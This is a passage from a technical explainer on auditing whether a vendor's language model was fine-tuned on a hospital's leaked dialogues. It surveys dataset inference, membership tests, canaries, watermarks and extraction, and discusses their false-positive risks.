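1. Collect a suspect set, which the vendor may have used, and a held-out set from the same source, which the vendor cannot have used. An author's held-out set might be unpublished drafts.
2. Split each set at random into two parts, A and B.
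3. Run many membership tests on every record in the A parts. These include the loss, Min-K%, zlib, comparisons with reference models, and comparisons with slightly altered copies of the text.
4. Fit a linear model that combines the results into one score, choosing the weights that best separate the suspect records in A from the held-out ones.
5. Apply the same weights to the B parts and run a t-test on the combined scores.

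The fourth step is needed because no single membership test worked on every kind of text. The fifth step needs fresh records because weights fitted to the A parts would separate the records in those parts to some extent even if they differed only by chance.

Maini and colleagues tried the procedure on Pythia, a family of open models trained on a public collection called the Pile. The Pile covers about 20 kinds of text, each with a portion used for training and a portion held out. The p-value was below 0.1 for every training portion, and above 0.5 whenever they compared two sets of held-out text. About 1,000 texts were enough for the test.

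They treated any p-value below 0.1 as a detection. That is lenient for an accusation, because even with a perfectly matched held-out set, the test would flag one innocent vendor in ten. The hospital would do better to choose a threshold of 0.01 or lower before looking at the results.

### Why the held-out set is the weak point

A t-test responds to any difference between the two groups, whether or not it comes from training. In the GPT-4o results described earlier, differences in the age of Wikipedia articles looked like evidence of membership. Maini and colleagues found the same problem with Min-K% on Pythia. Min-K% separated old articles, which Pythia had trained on, from newer ones with an AUC of about 0.7. The AUC was still 0.7 after they replaced the old articles with other Wikipedia text that Pythia had never trained on.

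The standard procedure can wrongly report training even when the texts it compares come from a random split of one person's writing. In *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025) collected 1,400 posts by a single blogger, shuffled them, and fine-tuned a Pythia model on some of them. They then tested two groups of posts that the model had not trained on. The procedure wrongly reported training in all five versions of the experiment, with p-values of 0.002 or less, although the two groups were so alike that a classifier trained to tell them apart had an AUC of only 0.52 to 0.59.

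Zhao and colleagues blame the posts' different topics. They found that taking more snippets from each post generally made the groups easier to tell apart. The t-test makes the problem worse because it counts every snippet as independent evidence. Twenty-five snippets from one post share a subject and vocabulary, so they carry much less information than 25 from different posts. The hospital can avoid this particular error by using only one dialogue per patient.

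A dishonest data owner could also exploit the weakness by supplying a held-out set that differs from the suspect set. Some researchers argue that no held-out set chosen after the fact can reliably limit false positives, and prefer markers placed in the data beforehand.

### Writing a synthetic held-out set

Many data owners have no suitable held-out set. An author, for example, may have published everything they wrote. Zhao and colleagues therefore generate one from the suspect data. Asking GPT-4 to paraphrase the suspect texts didn't work, because a classifier could distinguish the paraphrases from the originals with an AUC of 0.99. Words such as "remarkable" and "moreover" were far more common in the paraphrases.

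Their solution is to cut the documents into snippets of at most 64 tokens, shuffle them and divide them into two pools. They fine-tune a language model on the first pool. They then split each snippet in the second pool in two and have the model write a new ending for the first part. The real endings become the suspect set and the generated endings become the held-out set. The classifier's AUC on these two sets was 0.52.

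Some difference between human and generated text remains, and the blog experiment shows that even a small one can cause a false accusation. So Zhao and colleagues train two classifiers to tell real endings from generated ones. One uses only the text, and the other also uses the membership scores from the vendor's model. If the vendor didn't use the data, the scores should not help the second classifier.

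For example, the text-only classifier might give a generated ending a 54% chance of being generated and the matching real ending a 48% chance, a gap of 6 points. If the second classifier gives 60% and 44%, its gap is 16 points, so the membership scores have added 10 points. A t-test then checks whether the average increase over about 1,000 pairs is greater than zero.

On the blog posts, this gave a p-value of 0.01 for posts used in training and 0.13 for unseen posts. On 16 parts of the Pile, the p-value was below 0.05 for all 16 training sets and none of the unseen sets. However, four of the unseen sets had p-values between 0.06 and 0.09, so they would have been wrongly identified as training data at the 0.1 threshold that Maini and colleagues used.

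### Failures with small or mismatched datasets

*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, June 2026) tested these methods in conditions closer to a real audit. The researchers checked whether 25 models had been trained on particular datasets, many of them benchmarks, which are published question sets for measuring a model's ability. Only 201 of 335 results were correct, which is poor because a test that never flagged anything would have been right half the time in the simplest of the experiments.

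The standard procedure worked well when it had a properly matched held-out set. On four parts of the Pile and four sizes of Pythia, it was correct in 28 of 32 cases. All four errors were failures to detect web text that the models had trained on.

The procedure did much worse when it compared a benchmark's training questions with a held-out set drawn from the same benchmark's test questions. The developers of OLMo 2 trained it on the training questions of one mathematics benchmark, but not on those of MMLU or DROP. The procedure flagged all three benchmarks as training data for all three sizes of the model, so six of its nine positive results were false. Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that the training and test questions differ in difficulty, style or construction.

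The synthetic method failed for a different reason. With only 2,000 documents from each part of the Pile, the generator wrote endings that a text-only classifier could recognise with an AUC of 0.79 to 0.90, and the method was right in 12 of 32 cases. When Zarzecki and colleagues used a generator trained on nearly the full data, the AUC fell to about 0.55 and the method was right in 23 cases, but few owners of a private dataset have that much text.

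They also tested CoDeC, which places another example from the same dataset in the prompt and measures how often this makes the model worse at predicting a text. It gave high scores both to the parts of the Pile that Pythia had trained on and to matching parts it had not trained on. CoDeC may help compare many models on one dataset, but it can't show whether a vendor used one set of dialogues rather than a similar one.

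The results most relevant to the hospital come from seven medical models fine-tuned on two public sets of medical questions. The standard procedure never flagged the unseen questions, but it detected only four of the 14 cases of training and missed one of the two question sets in every model. Zarzecki and colleagues used default settings, so careful tuning might improve these figures. Even so, a negative result from this procedure is weak evidence that a vendor didn't use a dataset.

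### Tests that need only text

A vendor may refuse to provide log-probabilities. In *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) first looked at whether a model's answers alone could reveal its training data. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on about 15,000 instructions with example answers. On the 2,136 classification tasks in the dataset, the fine-tuned model closely matched the dataset's answer 869 times. But the model had already done so 168 times before fine-tuning, so simply counting close matches could wrongly suggest that a model was trained on the dataset.

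Their test compares the vendor's model with models whose training the auditor controls:

1. Take five open models that have not trained on the dataset, and make a second version of each by fine-tuning it on the dataset.
2. Keep only the records for which fine-tuning made all five models' answers much closer to the dataset's answer.
3. Send the questions from those records to the vendor's model, three times each.
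4. Count a record as a vote for training if the vendor's answer is clearly closer to the fine-tuned version's answer than to the original's, for all five pairs. Otherwise count it as a vote against.
5. Conclude that the vendor used the dataset if the votes for training are in the majority.

If 80 records remain after the second step and 55 of them indicate training, the auditor concludes that the vendor used the dataset. The second step is essential. When Zhou and colleagues used every record instead, the test indicated that no model had been trained on the dataset, because most records hardly changed the models' answers.

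They tested 160 models on four public instruction datasets, and the test was right every time. In a harder version, they split each dataset in half, trained models on one half and checked whether the test would wrongly flag them as trained on the other. It flagged five of 100 models, and adding more reference models reduced this to two. The hospital's case could resemble the harder version, since the vendor says it used licensed dialogues between patients and doctors.

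The test is also weaker if the vendor used only part of the dataset. It missed two of 40 models trained on 75% of the records. At 50%, it missed some models on every dataset, including three out of ten models on each of two datasets.

*Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more intrusive approach called CatShift. The auditor fine-tunes the vendor's model on part of the suspect dataset and measures how much its answers change on the rest, then does the same with data the model has certainly never seen. Training on familiar data should restore what the model had partly forgotten, so its answers should change more than with unseen data.

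CatShift scores the similarity between each answer before and after fine-tuning, then uses a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the scores for the suspect dataset with those for the unseen dataset. The test finds the similarity level where the shares of answers scoring below it differ most between the two datasets. If 60% of the answers for the suspect dataset score below 0.5, compared with 35% for the unseen dataset, the gap at that level is 25 percentage points. The p-value depends on the largest such gap and the number of answers.

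On a small Pythia model, CatShift had an AUC of 0.979. At a p-value threshold of 0.1, it detected 15 of 22 training sets with no false positives. A trial on GPT-3.5 gave a p-value of 0.00006 for books known to be in its training data and 0.71 for other books. The trial cost about $156 per dataset.

These experiments tested original training data, which the models had been trained on long before. Results might differ for recent fine-tuning data, because the model has had little time to forget it, which leaves little for further training to recover. Before relying on CatShift, the hospital would therefore need to try it on a model the hospital had fine-tuned itself. It would also need the vendor to provide a fine-tuning interface.

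### Distribution Provenance Audit

A vendor might use only some of a dataset or alter it before training, which makes individual records harder to recognise. *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, August 2026) describes Distribution Provenance Audit, which needs only text from the model. It measures how closely a large sample of that text, taken as a whole, resembles the owner's data, and does not test individual records.

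**Sampling the model.** The audit starts with prompts that have almost no content. A question-answering model gets blank tokens, and a model that continues text gets phrases such as "however" or "in conclusion". The first 100 outputs show what the model tends to write with little steering from the prompt. If the hospital used its own patients' questions instead, the answers would resemble the hospital's dialogues whatever the model had been trained on.

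These outputs are too alike to represent all the training data, so the audit uses them to create new prompts. It picks an output and converts it into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then moves the vector a short distance in a random direction:

new vector = old vector + α × (random direction of length 1)

A second program turns the new vector back into text, and another language model tidies the result into a question. The audit sends this question to the vendor's model and adds the answer to the sample. An answer about a chest infection might lead to a question about a persistent cough, and the answer to that might lead to one about asthma. The audit repeats these steps until the sample has about 2,000 answers.

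Huang and colleagues measured how much each prompting method distorted the final similarity score. The average error was 0.683 with prompts from unrelated subjects, 0.226 with empty prompts and 0.054 with their own method. Prompts taken from the owner's data gave an error of 0.046, but an auditor can't safely use those on a model that may not have been trained on that data. Their method could also help an attacker recover private information.

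**Scoring the similarity.** The audit first scores every word by how characteristic it is of a dataset:

r(w) = √f(w) × ln(f(w) / g(w))

Here f(w) is the word's share of all words in the dataset and g(w) is its share in general language. If "infection" makes up 0.2% of the words in the dialogues and 0.005% in general language, its score is √0.002 × ln 40 = 0.16. A drug name that is also 40 times as common as usual, but makes up only one in a million words in the dialogues, scores 0.004. The square root stops rare words from dominating the result.

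The audit uses these word scores to compare both wording and meaning. For wording, it compares how the scores are distributed in the two datasets, which gives a divergence γ that is zero when the distributions match. For meaning, it groups texts on similar subjects and compares how much of each dataset falls into each group, giving more weight to texts with characteristic words. This produces a number m between 0 and 1. The joint similarity is

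similarity = m / e^(kγ)

where k is a constant that sets how heavily a difference in wording counts. Two datasets must match in both respects to score highly. Huang and colleagues compared real dialogues from HealthCareMagic with medical conversations written by ChatGPT. The meaning score was 0.727 and the wording penalty 1.238, so the similarity was 0.727 / 1.238 = 0.587. For a reworded copy of the real dialogues, it was 0.994 / 1.029 = 0.966.

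The null hypothesis is that the similarity between the model's output and the owner's data is no more than 0.5. To allow for chance, the audit randomly resamples both collections many times and recalculates the similarity each time. It reports evidence of use only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is above 0.5. In the closest correct detection, the interval ran from 0.513 to 0.602. In the closest case involving independent data, it ran from 0.462 to 0.526, so the audit reported insufficient evidence.

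### The medical and legal experiments

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned three models with LoRA on medical reference text, on HealthCareMagic dialogues and on court judgments from Delaware. Their independent datasets were medical flashcards, the ChatGPT conversations and judgments from Arizona. The table gives the similarity scores for Llama-3-8B, where a score above 0.5 points to use:

| Training data | Data used in training | Other records from the same source | Independent data |
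|---|---|---|---|
| Medical reference text | 0.798 | Not tested | 0.299 |
| HealthCareMagic dialogues | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.432 |
| Delaware judgments | 0.616 | 0.608 | 0.393 |

The audit also worked when the vendor had tried to disguise the data. Averaged over a range of thresholds, it had a true positive rate of 95.6% and a false positive rate of 4.4%. In a trial on the commercial model GPT-4.1 nano, fine-tuned on 3,000 medical texts, the owner's data scored above 0.76 and the independent data scored about 0.42.

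Ordinary membership scores failed badly in the same setting. Huang and colleagues tested one on a model trained on an altered version of the HealthCareMagic dialogues. Lower scores should indicate members, but the real dialogues averaged 0.411 and the non-member ChatGPT conversations averaged 0.115. An auditor would have concluded that the model had trained on the ChatGPT conversations. The comparison set determined the result, as with the Wikipedia articles, because the ChatGPT conversations were simpler and more predictable than real dialogues, and this outweighed any trace of training.

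In the third column of the table, HealthCareMagic dialogues that the model had never trained on scored 0.615, almost as much as those it had trained on. A positive result from the new audit therefore shows that the vendor used data from this source, or from one very like it, but not that it used these particular records. The independent datasets were also easy to tell apart from the owner's data, because ChatGPT has a recognisable style and the Arizona judgments name the state. Real dialogues from two hospitals could be much more alike. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence weakens when datasets are statistically indistinguishable, or when the owner's data is a small part of a larger mixture.

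### Testing the hospital's dialogues

If the vendor provides log-probabilities, the hospital can use the standard procedure. It might take 1,000 leaked dialogues and 1,000 that never left its systems, each from a different patient. It would use half of each group to set the weights and the other half for the t-test.

The hospital's held-out set is better than most because it comes from the same months as the leak, but the leak may not have been random. If it came from one clinic's server, the leaked dialogues could include more heart patients, or more replies from one doctor who writes unusually short answers. The hospital should match the two groups by clinic, doctor, date and length as far as it can.

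The hospital can then check that the two groups match by running the whole procedure on models that it knows weren't trained on the leaked data. One is the base model, provided that its original training data can't have included the leak. Another is a copy of the base model that the hospital fine-tunes on public medical dialogues. This copy is the more demanding check because, like the vendor's model, it has learned the domain. If either model produces a small p-value, the two groups differ for some reason other than the vendor's training, and the hospital has to fix that before testing the vendor's model.

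The vendor may also have used only some of the leaked dialogues. In the earlier example, the average difference was 0.03. If only a fifth of the dialogues tested had been used in training, and each had the same effect as before, the difference would shrink to 0.006. With 500 dialogues in each group, t would be 0.6 and the p-value 0.26. Getting back to a t of 3.2 would take 25 times as many dialogues, or 12,500 in each group. It would be more practical for the hospital to test separately any batch the vendor probably obtained together, such as the files from one server.

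If the vendor provides only text, Blackbox Dataset Inference is the closest substitute. The hospital would fine-tune five open models on the leaked dialogues and check whether the assistant's answers are more like the models' answers before or after fine-tuning. As a control, it should fine-tune another model on the dialogues that never leaked and confirm that the test doesn't identify it as trained on the leaked ones. Distribution Provenance Audit can't distinguish the leaked dialogues from the others, since both come from the same hospital and would probably score about the same. It could still be useful if the vendor claimed to have trained only on synthetic conversations, because a high score for the hospital's dialogues would contradict that claim.

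## Bounding the risk of a false accusation

A membership test with a false positive rate of 1% flags 1% of the records that were not in the training data. The chance that an accusation based on the test is wrong is a different quantity, which also depends on how many of the tested records were in the training data. The 1% figure may itself be little better than a guess.

### Base rates and precision

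The base rate is the share of the tested records that were in the training data. Precision is the share of the flagged records that were:

precision = (base rate × TPR) / (base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × FPR)

On Llama-2 fine-tuned with LoRA on short news items, Ilić and colleagues' test caught 46.7% of members at an FPR of 1%. Suppose a test on 10,000 dialogues worked equally well. If 5,000 of them were members, it would flag about 2,335 members and 50 non-members, so 98% of the flags would be right. If only 100 were members, it would flag about 47 members and 99 non-members, and only 32% of the flags would be right. A stricter threshold flags fewer non-members but also catches fewer members. At an FPR of 0.1%, the same test caught 14.6% of members.

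| Base rate | Precision at 1% FPR | Precision at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 99% |
| 10% | 84% | 94% |
| 1% | 32% | 60% |
| 0.1% | 4% | 13% |

*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) measured the precision of LiRA, which compares a record's loss under many models trained with and without it. The attacker had 256 comparison models, trained on data from the same source as the audited model's, but had to use those models alone to set the threshold for calling a record a member. Earlier evaluations set the threshold using the audited model's own members and non-members, which no outside auditor could do.

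The table shows their results for classifiers of small photographs, with the threshold set for an FPR of 0.001%:

| How the developer trained the classifier | Members caught | Precision at 10% base rate | Precision at 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the original LiRA experiments | 3.99% | 99.5% | 94.7% |
| With standard measures against overfitting | 0.22% | 90.9% | 66.5% |
| With those measures, starting from a pretrained model | 0.08% | 70.8% | 49.1% |

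The classifiers in the first row were badly overfitted, with a loss 71 times as high on new photographs as on the training ones. The standard measures cut that ratio to 1.9 and slightly improved accuracy, so a competent developer would probably use them. But they also made the threshold unreliable, as the actual FPR in the second row averaged 0.033%, 33 times the target, and varied widely from model to model.

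Jebreel and colleagues repeated the experiment 12 times, changing only the random seed. LiRA flagged 4,833 photographs in at least one run but only 367 in all 12. The overall ranking of photographs was much more stable, with a rank correlation of 0.83 between runs. The exact figures may not apply to language models, but they suggest that the hospital should treat flagged dialogues as leads and report the list's precision for several plausible base rates.

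### Why the false positive rate is hard to establish

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that an outsider cannot establish the FPR of a membership test on a commercial model at all. Their argument has four steps:

1. To convince a third party such as a judge, the accuser must show that the test would rarely accuse a developer who hadn't used the data.
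2. That rate depends on how the model would have scored the record if the developer had trained it without that record.
3. Finding out would mean training such models. An outsider doesn't know the developer's other data or methods, and for a large model couldn't afford the training.
4. The model's scores on other texts are no substitute.

The fourth step matters most because auditors normally estimate the FPR from other texts, by running the test on one model and measuring the share of known non-members it flags. The rate in the second step concerns one record across many possible models. Zhang and colleagues give an invented example in which the two rates differ widely. Suppose that models trained without a certain record have a loss of 0 on it half the time and 1 otherwise, while their loss on every other non-member is always 1. A test that flags any loss below 0.5 would wrongly flag this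 record half the time, but an auditor who checked the test on the other non-members would find no false positives.

Suitable comparison texts are also hard to find. A news publisher might compare its old articles with ones published after the developer's data cutoff, but a difference in age alone can look like evidence of training, as it did with the Wikipedia articles. Using only articles from just before and just after the cutoff reduces the age difference but limits the test to a few weeks of text. The cutoff may also be a poor guide to which articles were in the data. A developer with a February 2023 cutoff could have collected its scientific papers much earlier, and some developers add data from after their official cutoff.

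Unpublished drafts come from the right period, but final versions are usually more polished. Publication also affects what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked the name Harry Potter at random from a list that also included Leo Osborne, and that a developer removes every excerpt of the books from a model's training data. The model would still assign the real text a higher probability than a version about Leo Osborne, because it was trained on encyclopedia articles, reviews and fan fiction about Harry Potter. A test that compared the two versions would wrongly indicate that the model was trained on the books.

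The hospital is in a better position than the publisher. Nobody reviews or quotes private dialogues between patients and doctors, so a leak probably didn't change much else in the vendor's data. The main weakness is still that the leak may not have been random.

### False positives on near-duplicates

A test with a low overall FPR can still have a high FPR on the records that matter most. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, imagine an auditor who gives a judge a list of flagged records and evidence that the test rarely errs. The accused developer responds by presenting records that closely resemble the flagged ones but were certainly not in the training data. If the test flags many of these too, the judge dismisses the case.

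Rezaei and Liu tried this with image classifiers. For each flagged photograph, they searched a separate public collection for the most similar pictures of the same kind of object. On one classifier, LiRA had an FPR of 0.011% on the auditor's test set and about 1.1% on these lookalikes, roughly 100 times as high. Across the five tests and three classifiers, the FPR rose by factors ranging from 1.3 to more than 1,800. The two smallest increases came from the same test on two classifiers, where it already wrongly flagged 68% and 29% of the non-members in the auditor's test set. Rezaei and Liu conclude that the tests can identify a group of similar records that a model has memorised, but not which of them it trained on.

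They compare the problem to one in firearms forensics. In some studies, examiners had to match ammunition to a gun and knew that the right gun was always among the choices. Their false positive rate was 0.02%. In a similar study without that guarantee, it was 1.5%.

Medical dialogues contain many near-duplicates because doctors paste in the same advice about antibiotics and clinics copy wording from the same guidelines. The vendor's licensed data could easily include a reply that is almost identical to a leaked one. For each flagged dialogue, the hospital should find the most similar dialogues that never leaked, ideally by the same doctor about the same complaint, and run the test on them. If the test flags 10 out of 100, its FPR for that kind of dialogue is about 10%, even if its overall FPR is 1%.

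### Comparison models as controls

The third step of the argument is weaker for fine-tuning. The hospital can't retrain a large model from scratch, but it can extend the earlier check, which used a copy of the base model fine-tuned on public medical dialogues. It can fine-tune many such copies without the leaked dialogues, run the complete test on each, and count how often the test wrongly indicates that the model was trained on them. This directly estimates the false positive rate needed in the second step.

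A low FPR takes many models to establish. If n comparison models produce no false positives, the true rate could still be as high as

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

with 95% confidence. With 20 models the limit is 14%, with 100 it is 3%, and with 300 it is 1%. This is affordable for a small fine-tuning job. Ilić and colleagues completed each fine-tuning run and its evaluation within an hour on one H200, a graphics processor for data centres. At that speed, 300 runs would take at most 300 hours of processor time.

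The harder problem is that the hospital doesn't know how the vendor trained its model. The hospital can train comparison models on several public medical datasets, varying the learning rate, the number of passes and the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning. The limit then applies only to models trained in those ways, which may not include the vendor's. For example, the vendor's licensed data might come from a neighbouring clinic that uses the same reply templates as the hospital. The shared templates would cause false positives that no comparison model trained on public data would reveal. The LiRA results show that a threshold can drift even when the comparison models closely match the audited one.

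Zhang and colleagues accept that membership tests are sound when the tester controls the training, but they deny that a low FPR on such models is any evidence about the FPR on a commercial one. That seems too strong for fine-tuning, where the auditor can reproduce much more of the process. However, they are right that the hospital cannot use its own trials to guarantee a limit on the FPR for the vendor's model.

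If the vendor denies using the leaked dialogues, it could resolve most of this uncertainty by giving its training data and settings to an independent laboratory. The laboratory would remove any leaked dialogues it found, repeat the fine-tuning several times and test the resulting models. If these models scored the leaked dialogues about as highly as the vendor's model does, the score would not be evidence against the vendor.

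### A limit that holds for any innocent model

A data owner can bound the FPR without training any models by placing a canary, which is a random marker, in the data before sharing it. Suppose the hospital prepares a list of 1,000 random strings of the same length and format. It draws one at random as the canary, adds it to the dialogues it shares with outside companies, and never uses the other 999. If it later suspects a model, it computes the model's loss on all 1,000 strings and ranks the strings from lowest loss to highest. It accuses the vendor only if the canary is among the first k.

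A model that never trained on the marked dialogues may rank the strings in a strange order. But that order is the same whichever string the hospital drew, and at most k strings can be in the first k places. Because the hospital drew its marker at random, the chance that it is one of those k is at most k divided by 1,000. This is true of every innocent model, so it doesn't matter which base model, data or settings the vendor used. If X is the set of possible markers and |X| is their number,

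FPR ≤ k / |X|

With 1,000 markers, the chance of a false accusation is at most 0.1% if the hospital requires the real marker to rank first, and at most 1% if it accepts any of the first ten places. The ranking also solves the problem of the record with an unpredictable loss. A model might have an unusually low loss on a string it never trained on, but this would lead to a false accusation only if the hospital happened to draw that string.

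The limit holds only if the owner draws the marker uniformly at random and the choice affects the model only through the marked data. Harry Potter's name fails the second condition, even if Rowling drew it at random from a list, because it also appears in other people's writing. A meaningless string that nobody reads or repeats should meet that condition.

Before it runs the test, the hospital should also record the marker and the value of k, ideally with a third party, so that it can't choose them to fit the result. If it tests many vendors, the risks add up. With a limit of 0.1% per vendor, testing 20 innocent vendors would carry up to a 2% chance of at least one false accusation.

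How much a positive result proves still depends on the base rate. Suppose the hospital thinks there is a 1% chance that a particular vendor used its data, and the test detects real use 90% of the time. With an FPR of 1%, a positive result would raise that chance to 48%. With an FPR of 0.1%, it would raise it to 90%. A long list of unused markers takes almost no effort to make, so there is little reason to stop at 100.

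The hospital can no longer mark the leaked dialogues, but they may already contain something that works like a marker. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a publisher could add a random nine-digit identifier to every article. If the hospital's software puts a random reference number in every reply, the hospital can compare the real number in each leaked reply with random alternatives. For a model that was not trained on the dialogues, the real number would rank in the better half about 50% of the time. The probability of this happening in 130 or more of 200 dialogues would be less than one in 50,000. Consecutive numbers, or numbers that encode the date or clinic, would not be suitable. The test would also fail to detect training on the dialogues if the vendor had removed the numbers first.

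### Canaries, watermarks and verbatim text

Zhang and colleagues name three kinds of evidence that can support an accusation. The first is a canary, which a website might hide in its page code, where normally only automated data collectors would find it.

The second is a watermark, a statistical pattern in the choice of words. In a common design, a secret random key divides the vocabulary into green and red tokens (words or parts of words) at each position, and the software that writes or rewrites the text uses green ones slightly more often. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens. In one example, the text had 28 green tokens where about 9 would be expected by chance, and the probability of that happening by chance is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁴. A model trained on watermarked text also tends to produce more green tokens, though the effect is weaker. Zhang and colleagues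 cite research that detected this when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. The key serves the same purpose as a canary because the owner draws it at random from a huge number of possible keys.

The third is a long passage of the training text that the model reproduces word for word. The argument for it also rests on counting:

FPR ≲ (number of prompts tried) / (number of plausible outputs)

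Suppose the hospital tries 10,000 prompts and gets back 50 tokens that exactly match a leaked dialogue. Even if each token had only two plausible choices, there would be 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, possible passages. The chance of a coincidental match across all 10,000 prompts would be about one in 100 billion.

This calculation assumes that all plausible passages are about equally likely, which is often untrue. A model that continues "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8" hasn't revealed any training data, and neither has one that repeats text from the prompt. An exact account of one patient's unusual fall would be strong evidence, unlike a standard warning about antibiotics. The hospital would still have to check that the base model doesn't produce the same passage, since the text could have come from the base model's training data.

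### Invisible characters

*Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (Li, Eichler and colleagues, 2025) introduces a canary that an auditor can test with text output alone. The canary is made of invisible Unicode characters, which leave the visible text unchanged, and has two parts, a cue and a reply. The owner divides a document into chunks and inserts most of the cue repeatedly between the words of one chunk, and the end of the cue followed by the reply in the next. A model that trains on many such documents learns that the reply follows the cue. To test a model, the auditor sends it a passage containing the cue and checks whether the output contains the reply.

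A trusted third party gives the owner a set of K markers, and the owner picks one at random to use. The auditor repeats the test with the unused markers and ranks all K by how often their replies appear. If the auditor makes an accusation only when the owner's marker ranks in the top k, the false positive rate is at most k/K.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on 1,000 blog posts, poems or news articles, training small added sets of weights, as in LoRA. In most cases, 40 of these documents carried the marker. The test detected the marker in 29 of 30 combinations of marker, model and kind of text (about 96.7%). In more than 100,000 attempts, none of the 99 unused markers produced its reply. The observed FPR was zero, and with 100 markers in total, the guaranteed limit is 1%.

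The owner needs to mark enough documents. With ten marked documents, the models almost never produced the reply. The rate rose sharply above a threshold that depended on the model and the text. For blog posts, the threshold was about 40 documents with Llama-2 and 60 with Mistral. Adding more unmarked text didn't consistently weaken the effect, even when only 0.25% of the documents carried a marker.

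The markers survived six standard procedures for cleaning training data, but a vendor that looks for invisible characters can easily delete them. The test would then miss real use, but a false accusation would be no more likely. Someone who knew the marker could plant it in unrelated data, and the method has no protection against that. Li and colleagues don't claim that the method works for reinforcement learning or every kind of full fine-tuning. They also warn that hidden characters may be unacceptable in official electronic documents, which could rule them out for a hospital's original records. The hospital could still add them to copies it sends to outside companies.

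### Watermarks that rewrite the text

*Leave No Trace* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2025) describes a text-only test called TRACE. The dataset's owner watermarks it by having a language model rephrase all of it while a secret key influences the choice of words. To test a suspect model, the auditor sends it questions from the original dataset and collects about 100,000 tokens of output. The auditor then uses the key to score the 40,000 tokens where another language model was least certain what would come next, because the watermark has most influence when several words would fit. The average score should be 0.5 if the suspect model never trained on the rephrased data.

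They fine-tuned three models with LoRA on four datasets. For medical questions, the p-value was 2 × 10⁻¹⁷² with Llama-3.2-3B but 0.05 with the similarly sized Phi-3. Evidence of the watermark was still overwhelming after a Llama model trained on another 2.94 million unmarked examples, though the p-value rose from 2.2 × 10⁻⁹⁴ to 2.6 × 10⁻³⁶.

There is much less evidence on false positives. The researchers tested 12 combinations of model and dataset without watermarked training, and the lowest p-value was 0.10. Twelve trials without a false positive are compatible with a true false-positive rate as high as 22%. The formula for the p-values also seems inaccurate. Six of the 12 values were 0.98 or higher, and an accurate formula would produce a value that high only about 2% of the time. One possible reason is that the formula treats every token as independent evidence, although models often repeat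 phrases. These errors made an accusation less likely, but errors with another model or key could make one more likely.

With the ranking method, the auditor can score the same output with the real key and 999 unused ones, and make an accusation only if the real key ranks first. The false positive rate is then at most 0.1% even if the p-value formula is wrong, provided that the owner drew the key at random and the prompts contain no watermarked text.

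Rephrasing is also a serious drawback. The rephrased datasets scored between 0.85 and 0.91 for similarity to the originals, where 1 means identical in meaning. Phi-3 answered medical questions noticeably worse after training on the rephrased version, although most other models were little affected. Marking half of the dataset was enough for strong detection in the medical trial, but a hospital would still have to check every rephrased dialogue for changes in doses, symptoms or instructions.

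*LexiMark* (German, Antebi and colleagues, 2025) makes smaller changes. It replaces at most a few words in each sentence with rarer synonyms, which a model is more likely to memorise. The auditor then runs an ordinary membership test, which needs log-probabilities. With Mistral-7B and five replacements per sentence, the share of book excerpts that the test detected at an FPR of 5% rose from 30.2% to 90.9%. For company emails, it rose only from 27.7% to 31.2%. The watermark also made it easier to detect a whole dataset. In a trial with book excerpts and Llama-1-7B, a statistical test needed six records from each group to reach an average p-value below 0.05, compared with about 40 without the watermark.

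LexiMark makes members easier to detect but doesn't bound the FPR. The auditor has to compare the suspect texts with other marked texts that the vendor certainly didn't use, and any difference between the two groups could cause a false accusation. The replacements can also change the meaning. German and colleagues give the example of a board that "discussed" a merger, where "debated" would be acceptable but "argued" would suggest a conflict. Replacing "severe" with "acute" in a doctor's reply would be worse, because the words have different medical meanings.

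### When the vendor has rewritten the data

*On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (Ertan, Böge and colleagues, 2026) describes a dispute between a prosecutor, an accused developer and a judge. The prosecutor has a text and can query the model. The developer knows what was in the training data and may have reworded it before training. The judge can't see the data and has to decide in advance what score would count as proof. A reliable test in this setting should give about the same score when someone rewords a text without changing its meaning.

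Ertan and colleagues found that existing membership tests don't meet this requirement. The tests were weaker when the developer had trained on rewritten text, even though the model had learned the content. Some evidence remained after full fine-tuning, but the researchers conclude that a membership test isn't enough by itself to decide a copyright case. An auditor could lower the threshold to catch rewritten data, but the test would then also flag more non-members.

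Rewriting can also remove a canary or weaken a watermark. The k/|X| limit on the risk of a false accusation still holds, because it concerns models that never trained on the marked data. A marker that ranks first therefore gives the hospital strong evidence, even against a vendor that rewrites its training data. If the marker ranks lower, the vendor may still have used the dialogues and removed the marker.

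## Recovering the text and make-up of the fine-tuning data

The tests so far start from text the hospital already has, so they can't show whether the vendor also used another clinic's letters or what kinds of patient appear in the training dialogues. To investigate those questions, the hospital can try to get the assistant to reproduce its training text (extraction). It can also use a large sample of the assistant's output to estimate facts about the whole dataset (property inference).

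### What counts as extracted text

Researchers usually measure extraction with passages they know a model trained on. They split each passage into an opening and a continuation, often of 50 tokens each, give the model the opening, and compare its output with the true continuation. Verbatim extraction requires an exact match, near-verbatim extraction allows a few added, missing or changed tokens, and semantic extraction requires only the same content, even if the wording differs.

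The result also depends on how the software chooses each token. With greedy decoding it always takes the most likely token, so an opening can lead to only one continuation. Probabilistic extraction measures how often the true continuation would appear if the software drew tokens at random, as chat services usually do. If y₁ to y₅₀ are the tokens of the true continuation, that probability is

p = p(y₁ | opening) × p(y₂ | opening, y₁) × … × p(y₅₀ | opening, y₁, …, y₄₉)

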